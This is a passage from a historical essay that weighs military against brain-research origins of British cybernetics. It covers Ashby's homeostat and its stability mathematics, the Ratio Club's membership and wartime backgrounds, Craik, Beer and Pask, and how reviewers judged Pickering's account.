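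Ashby's wartime links are thin. Husbands and Holland do not include him among the future cyberneticians who worked on radar or gunnery, and they say most of the others with medical training spent the war as doctors or in medical research. Ashby wrote to Craik in 1944, but about Craik's book *The Nature of Explanation*, which concerns how thought models the world.

His hospital employers did not commission the work either. Pickering titles one part of his chapter "Ashby's Hobby", and Ashby's wife used the same word in a letter. Ashby worked out his theory in private notebooks begun in 1928, and he was ambitious for it. In June 1944 he noted a plan to publish on political and economic organisation, "make a stir", and then reveal that it all came from his neurophysiology. His letter to *Nature* the next year, on how controls affect stability, was part of this plan. During the war, at least,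 Ashby was applying ideas about the brain to society.

### How the homeostat works

The homeostat consisted of four identical units, each with a magnet and a needle that could swing to either side of a central position. The needle's position determined how much current the unit sent to the other three units and back to itself. Each unit's settings controlled how strongly an incoming current pushed its needle, and in which direction. If somebody pushed one needle, the other three moved, and their movement acted on the first.

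If one ignores the inertia of the magnets, the movement of the first needle follows the equation

dx₁/dt = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂ + a₁₃x₃ + a₁₄x₄

where x₁ to x₄ are the distances of the four needles from the centre, and each a gives the strength and direction of one unit's effect on the first. The other three needles follow equations of the same form. The values of a decide whether the needles settle down or run away.

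A simplified version with two units shows why. Suppose that each needle tends to return to the centre by itself but also feels the other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + ax₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + bx₁

The needles settle if the product ab is less than 1 and keep moving away from the centre if it is greater than 1. With a = 2 and b = −2, the product is −4 and any disturbance dies out. If an operator reverses one connection, so that b = 2, the product becomes 4 and each needle drives the other further from the centre.

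An ordinary control device would stay unstable. A thermostat with its connections reversed, for example, keeps heating a hot room. In the homeostat, a needle that left its safe range tripped a relay, which moved a rotary switch forward one position. This gave the unit a new set of connection strengths, which Ashby had drawn from a table of random numbers. If the new value of b was 0.3, say, the product would be 0.6 and the needles would return to the centre. If the new value was no better, the needle would stray and the switch would move again. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, so the machine could try 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Ashby called this capacity ultrastability. In *Andy Pickering*, an interview for The Santiago Boys, a podcast about the Chilean project, Pickering describes an ultrastable system as one that "reconfigures itself until it reaches equilibrium", whatever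 its situation, and contrasts it with a programmed machine.

A servomechanism with a fixed target corrects its state while its wiring stays the same. The homeostat also corrected its state, but when correction failed, it changed its wiring until its needles stayed within set limits. The builder decided how far a needle could move before the relay tripped, and the machine could not change that limit.

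Unlike Wiener's predictor, which calculated its next output from a record of the pilot's earlier movements, the homeostat kept no record of the past. If an old disturbance returned after the switches had moved on, it had to search all over again. The artificial intelligence researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert wrote in 1969 that one could hardly speak of learning in a machine that "so relentlessly ignores its experience". This is a good criticism of the homeostat as a model of the brain. The homeostat also couldn't pick up one person's habits, the ability that made the predictor seem uncanny in Galison's account.

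### Psychiatry and the homeostat

Ashby's publications support Pickering's emphasis on brain research better than his emphasis on psychiatric treatment. In Asaro's list, Ashby's papers on convulsive therapy date from 1949 to 1954, and his first paper on leucotomy, or lobotomy, is also from 1949. These papers came after the homeostat, and the earliest appeared about nine years after "Adaptiveness and Equilibrium". Ashby found an application for his theory in shock therapy, but given these dates, the theory is unlikely to have come from it.

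Ashby applied the homeostat to psychiatry in a 1954 paper. He used the term "essential variables" for the quantities that an organism must keep within limits to survive. In the homeostat, these were the currents that tripped the relays. Ashby thought that heredity sets the limits in living things and sometimes sets them wrongly. His example was a child born unable to feel pain, who injures himself again and again. In terms of the machine, the needle leaves the safe range and no relay trips, so nothing makes the child change his behaviour. In the preface to *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby wrote that his aim throughout had been to find out how to restore a sick organism to normal function. The preface is good evidence of what he wanted from cybernetics by then, though it cannot show what first led him to it.

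### The bomb control units

One reviewer of *The Cybernetic Brain* wrote that the homeostat was "literally four Royal Air Force bomb control units" and that Pickering "radically downplays the obvious military inspiration".

The parts do show that Ashby depended on the war in a practical sense. He was a hospital researcher building the machine as a hobby, so he needed cheap switchgear, and the armed forces had plenty to spare in the late 1940s. Without it he might have built the homeostat later, or never. But the parts would show that the war inspired the design only if they had suggested the idea to him. That is unlikely, because Ashby had been writing about adaptation and equilibrium for eight years when the machine appeared. Boden says that Walter built his tortoises from war surplus and bits of old alarm clocks, and the surplus parts are no more evidence that the war inspired them than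 the clock parts are evidence that clockmaking did.

The reviewer's case would be stronger if the bomb control units had already reconnected themselves at random until they were stable when they were used in aircraft, as they later did in the homeostat. He says the units were designed to keep working through a wide range of disturbances. But many devices do that by resisting disturbance, as a well-built bridge does, which is very different from changing their own connections.

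Later military interest in Ashby's theory is easier to document. Pickering writes that by the 1950s Ashby had come to see his cybernetics as a general theory that could apply to the British economy, the evolution of species and adaptive autopilots. In 1963, 23 years after "Adaptiveness and Equilibrium", he contributed a paper, "Systems and Information", to a symposium whose proceedings the US Air Force published. A version of the paper also appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Military Electronics*.

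## The Ratio Club and the judgement of historians

The Ratio Club is a wider test of Pickering's claim, because he did not choose its members. John Bates, a neurologist at the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases in London, founded it in 1949 as a dining club for cybernetics. Its members included Walter, Ashby and the mathematician Alan Turing, but not Beer or Pask.

### How Bates chose the members

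Husbands and Holland reconstructed the club's history from its papers and from interviews with surviving members. Bates had the idea for the club in July 1949, around the time of a Cambridge symposium on animal behaviour. He wrote to Walter that he knew about 15 people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". His first list had 13 names, including his own, and he described two of the men on it, Thomas Gold and John Pringle, as "ex radar zoologists". The club had 17 members when it first met on 14 September 1949, in a basement room of the hospital, with McCulloch as guest speaker. Turing and three others joined later, bringing the total to 21. Bates admitted no professors because he wanted people to argue without worrying about rank. The club met regularly until 1955 and held a reunion in 1958.

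The number of brain scientists in the Ratio Club is weak evidence about British cybernetics as a whole, because of how Bates chose the members. He told the control engineer John Westcott that he wanted half of them to be physiologists and psychologists with "electrical leanings", and the other half to be communications and electrical people with biological interests. His notes for the first meeting describe the membership as a somewhat arbitrary group, drawn from a network around his friends. Since Bates was a neurologist, those friends were likely to include many brain scientists.

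The members' wartime work is more informative. Husbands and Holland name nine future members who worked on radar, two who studied gunnery, and two who broke codes at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Thirteen members worked on the brain, the nerves or psychology when they joined, counting Harold Shipton, the engineer who developed EEG equipment with Walter. Five people belong to both this group and the wartime group.

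| Background | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, nerve or psychological research, with no recorded work on radar, gunnery or codes | 8 | Ashby, Horace Barlow, George Dawson, Turner McLardy, Pat Merton, William Rushton, D. A. Sholl, Eliot Slater |
| Both | 5 | Bates, W. E. Hick, Pringle, Shipton, Walter |
| Wartime radar or codebreaking, with a main field outside brain research in 1949 | 8 | Gold, I. J. Good, Victor Little, Donald MacKay, Turing, Albert Uttley, Westcott, Philip Woodward |

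Gold is a borderline case, since in 1949 he was working on a theory of the inner ear in a zoology department.

Of the 21 members, 13 were brain scientists and 13 had done technical war work, so anyone who counted only the first group would decide for Pickering, and anyone who counted only the second would decide for a military origin. All eight members in the last row had done technical war work, which is hardly surprising, because Bates was looking for electrical people and a British electrical engineer of the right age had probably spent the war on radar or something like it.

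The 13 brain scientists are the better test. Only five of them had worked on radar or gunnery before coming to cybernetics, which supports Pickering. In their article on McCulloch, Husbands and Holland explain that Britain did very little biological research for the war and drafted most of its biologists into communications and radar. Many of the brain scientists avoided this work because they had medical training. McLardy, for example, worked as a psychiatrist in a German prison camp.

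The list gives less support to the psychiatric part of his claim, since only Ashby, McLardy and Slater were psychiatrists. The others studied subjects such as vision, muscles, reaction times and insect nerves.

### Craik and the gunners

In his notes for the first meeting, Bates wrote "No Craik" and underlined it three times. Kenneth Craik had died in 1945 at 31, and somebody proposed naming the club after him. His wartime talk with Walter had contributed to the tortoises. He had studied philosophy at Edinburgh, then moved to Cambridge in 1936 for a doctorate in psychology and physiology. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) he argued that the mind is a kind of machine that builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events, and he saw no reason in principle why a man-made device could not do the same.

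Craik published the book during his war work on how people operate and service artillery. Bates and Hick worked closely with him on how gunners follow a moving target by eye and on the design of tank controls. After his death they helped edit his notes for "Theory of the Human Operator in Control Systems", which appeared in 1948 and treated a man as one element in a control system. Wiener and Bigelow had similarly described the gunner and the gun in the same mathematical terms.

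Britain therefore had a line of work that came from gunnery but did not depend on Wiener. Boden calls the club the nucleus of a British tradition that started independently of the American one, and Craik's career supports her. That does not make the tradition independent of the war, and Boden herself notes that several members came from wartime signals or intelligence work. Craik's military work is also easy to underestimate from published sources. McCulloch complained in 1949 that it was "so buried in Governmental reports" that readers could get only his one short book.

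Craik does not fit neatly into Pickering's definition of cybernetics either. A brain that builds models of the world is closer to Pickering's organ of knowledge than to his adaptive brain. But Craik valued these models because they help an animal prepare for emergencies, so his view of the brain combined knowledge with adaptation.

### From radar to the brain

In a 1952 draft, Bates gave his own explanation of how his friends came to have Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared. He wrote that they would not acknowledge "any particular indebtedness to Wiener", because the ideas had been common knowledge among biologists who met engineers during the war. He was describing his own career as well. The Wellcome Collection's guide to his papers, *Bates, John A.V., and the Ratio Club*, includes his wartime research on gunnery, and its catalogue lists correspondence from 1948–49 about a talk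 on cybernetics for the Admiralty's signal and radar establishment.

Husbands and Holland describe how biologists who worked on radar began to think of a radar set as an artificial sense organ, and saw that the theory of extracting a signal from noise might also apply to natural senses such as vision. Some engineers moved into biology. MacKay had spent part of the war designing what he called "artificial sense organs for naval gun-directors". As a doctoral student after the war, he heard people describe the brain as a digital computer, felt sure that this was wrong, and took up brain research to find out what it was instead. Shipton, a former farm labourer, had trained in radar with the Royal Air Force. Before his discharge he was sent to find out why Walter was buying so much surplus military electronics, and he stayed to work with him.

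Members also picked up such methods at the club itself. Barlow, then a doctoral student in physiology, had not worked on radar during the war. Bates sent him recent papers by the American engineer Claude Shannon on information theory, the mathematical study of how much information a signal carries. Woodward, a mathematician at the main military radar centre, the Telecommunications Research Establishment in Malvern, then taught the subject at club meetings. In a 1953 paper on the frog's retina, Barlow suggested that the eye filters what it receives and passes on what is useful to the animal, and that certain cells act as fly detectors. He later said that he saw much of his work since then "as flowing from those evening meetings".

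Barlow's case supports a military contribution to British brain research, but not Galison's claim about character. Radar engineers had to find a faint echo among random disturbances, and random noise resembles Wiener's Augustinian devil more than a pilot who changes course to deceive the gunner. Barlow's theory of the retina doesn't need an enemy either, so it looks like a life jacket in Galison's terms.

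In May 1955 the members spent two days touring the Malvern establishment, Ashby's mental hospital and Walter's institute. At Malvern, Uttley's group showed them an apparatus whose operator used a joystick to make one dot follow another, much as Wiener and Bigelow's subjects had chased a target across a wall. At the hospital, Ashby demonstrated a machine with partly random connections that he had built to study how a randomly wired brain might learn. By then the club's brain researchers and military engineers were working on related problems, whatever had first brought them to cybernetics.

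Ashby owed less to war work than the other well-known members. In their history of the club, Husbands and Holland credit him with introducing the idea that the nervous system corrects itself by negative feedback in 1940, three years before Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. They are more cautious in their article on McCulloch, where they explain that the equations in Ashby's papers of 1940 and 1945 allowed for feedback loops, but that he did not explicitly mention feedback mechanisms. McCulloch brought up negative feedback in a letter to Ashby in 1946, and Ashby made it an explicit part of his theory over the next few years. Ashby's priority is therefore secure for adaptation and equilibrium, but less so for negative feedback, the idea at the centre of Galison's account.

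Holland and Husbands (2011), in *The origins of British cybernetics*, give the clearest overall judgement. They conclude that the club grew out of a distinctively British strand of work that was "mainly fuelled" by sending biologists to do engineering during the war, and that it emphasised applying cybernetic ideas to biology and the brain. By their account, Pickering is right about the subject but gives too little weight to the war. "Mainly" is stronger than the membership list alone supports, since eight of the 13 brain scientists had no wartime engineering job. But Holland and Husbands also draw on letters and interviews, and the five who did have such a job included the man who founded and ran the club.

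Williams (2024) argues in an Oxford thesis, *A serendipity of mavericks*, that the Ratio Club was neither the whole of British cybernetics nor its most significant part, although historians have concentrated on it. If so, a count of the club's members can refute a claim that British cybernetics had a single origin, but it cannot show how common each origin was across the country.

### Beer and Pask

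The two younger men in Pickering's book had different military connections. Beer joined the Royal Artillery as a gunner in 1944, served in India as a company commander and then as an intelligence officer, and ended his service as an army psychologist. Pickering says Beer took no part in the wartime development of operations research. He came to it by trying to use symbolic logic to organise large numbers of men, and first heard of the field when he returned to England. In 1949 he joined a steel company in Sheffield, where he set up what was probably the first operations research group in Britain outside the armed forces.

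Beer soon defined cybernetics by what operations research could not do. In *Cybernetics and Management* (1959) he classified systems as simple, complex or exceedingly complex. Operations research could deal with a company's stockholding or profitability, because these were predictable enough to calculate. He assigned the exceedingly complex systems to cybernetics, and these were only the economy, the brain and the company as a whole. Galison counts operations research among his Manichean sciences, so Beer entered cybernetics through a field with a military origin. But he turned to cybernetics for something operations research did not offer, a way for a company to survive in surroundings that nobody could fully predict.

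Pask's military connection came later. Bird and Di Paolo write in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* that he did no national service and discovered Wiener's book as a student at Cambridge. In 1953 he built Musicolour, a light show that responded to musicians and responded less when they repeated themselves. In 1956 he, his wife Elizabeth and the physicist Robin McKinnon-Wood applied for a patent covering SAKI, a machine for training typists to punch data cards.

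SAKI stored a trainee's response times as electric charges, one for each item in an exercise. It then gave less time and dimmer cues for the items the trainee had mastered, and more help with the others. An earlier design had made the whole exercise harder or easier at once, so the task was alternately too hard and too easy, and trainees' performance swung back and forth. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had described this kind of instability in machines and patients, and Pask encountered it in people learning an office skill.

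The armed forces later became interested in this work. The author's note in Pask's *Micro Man* lists research for the US Army, the US Air Force and the British Ministry of Defence since 1960. Pask prepared a paper under an Air Force contract for an international cybernetics congress (Pask 1967). The Air Force also sponsored Pask and Scott's *Research into the Adaptively Controlled Instruction of Compensatory Tracking Skills* (1969). In compensatory tracking, a trainee watches an error on a display and works a control to cancel it. Wiener, Bigelow, Craik, Bates and Hick had studied people doing similar tasks.

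These contracts and the naval funding that Mirowski pointed out show that Pask's cybernetics was useful to armed forces for many years. They cannot show that it had military origins, because Musicolour and SAKI were older. They matter more to the question of whether his work was military in character, since a sponsor can influence which problems a researcher takes up. Even so, the Air Force was paying for a method that Pask had first developed to train office workers.

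### How reviewers judged Pickering's contrast

Husbands, Holland and Williams used archives to study the origins of British cybernetics. The reviewers of *The Cybernetic Brain* were mostly interested in its philosophy, and some repeated its contrast between military and British cybernetics without testing it. Goodwin, for instance, describes the British tradition in Pickering's account as less militarist and more artistic than people generally suppose. One reviewer did dispute the contrast, objecting that the homeostat consisted of bomb control units, but he still praised the book for recovering a future that never arrived.

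M. Beatrice Fazi (2011), in *Cybernetics in Action*, thinks Pickering provides good evidence that the study of adaptation had less to do with the military than with Laing's psychiatry, radical theatre and psychedelic art. Most of her examples come from the 1960s, so they are evidence of the field's later development rather than its origins. She also sets out Pickering's two replies to those who call cybernetics militarist, which are that it has psychiatric roots and that "sciences are not tainted forever by the moral circumstances of their birth". The second reply makes the first unnecessary, because it defends cybernetics even if its origins were military. It also directly contradicts Galison's argument about genealogy.

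Fazi's most useful criticism for the historical question is that computer science is almost absent from the book. Goodwin reports a similar complaint from Mirowski, who thought Pickering had ignored the computer as the emblem of the cybernetic view of the world. A history of British cybernetics that omits computing also omits several of the people with the closest military ties, which affects the balance between war and brain research. Turing and Good had worked with early computers at Bletchley Park, and Uttley had built a navigation computer for aircraft.

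### Origins outside both accounts

Other historians have found origins that neither Galison nor Pickering puts at the centre. In *Between Human and Machine*, David Mindell (2002) traces feedback engineering in the United States before cybernetics, through naval gun control from the First World War onwards, telephone amplifiers at Bell Laboratories, and servomechanisms at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By his account, Wiener came late to a field that engineers had already built. Mindell therefore gives Wiener a smaller role than Galison does and starts the military history earlier. He also adds a civilian origin, because the telephone engineers used negative feedback to reduce distortion on long-distance lines.

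Ronald Kline (2015), in *The Cybernetics Moment*, stresses that cybernetics never had one settled meaning. Some scientists took it to be a universal science of control and communication, while others used the name for a branch of engineering or for modelling the brain. If Kline is right, part of the disagreement about origins comes from these different uses of the word. Galison's account fits the cybernetics that Wiener derived from prediction and control, while Pickering's fits the cybernetics of the adaptive brain.

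Bernard Geoghegan (2023), in *Code*, looks for the origins of cybernetics in the human sciences and the charitable foundations that supported them, above all the Rockefeller Foundation. Before the war, these foundations hoped that technical methods could help manage social conflict. Warren Weaver, who supervised Wiener's predictor project, also directed the Rockefeller Foundation's natural science programme from 1932. He therefore belongs to both the military and the philanthropic history.

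Andrés Burbano and Everardo Reyes pointed in 2022 to the Mexican physiology behind Arturo Rosenblueth's contribution. Rosenblueth had worked at Harvard with Walter Cannon, the physiologist who coined the word "homeostasis" for the way the body keeps conditions such as its temperature steady. In 1944 he moved to the National Institute of Cardiology in Mexico City, where Wiener joined him for further research. Ashby named the homeostat after Cannon's idea, so prewar physiology influenced cybernetics on both sides of the Atlantic, through Ashby and through Rosenblueth, Wiener's closest collaborator.
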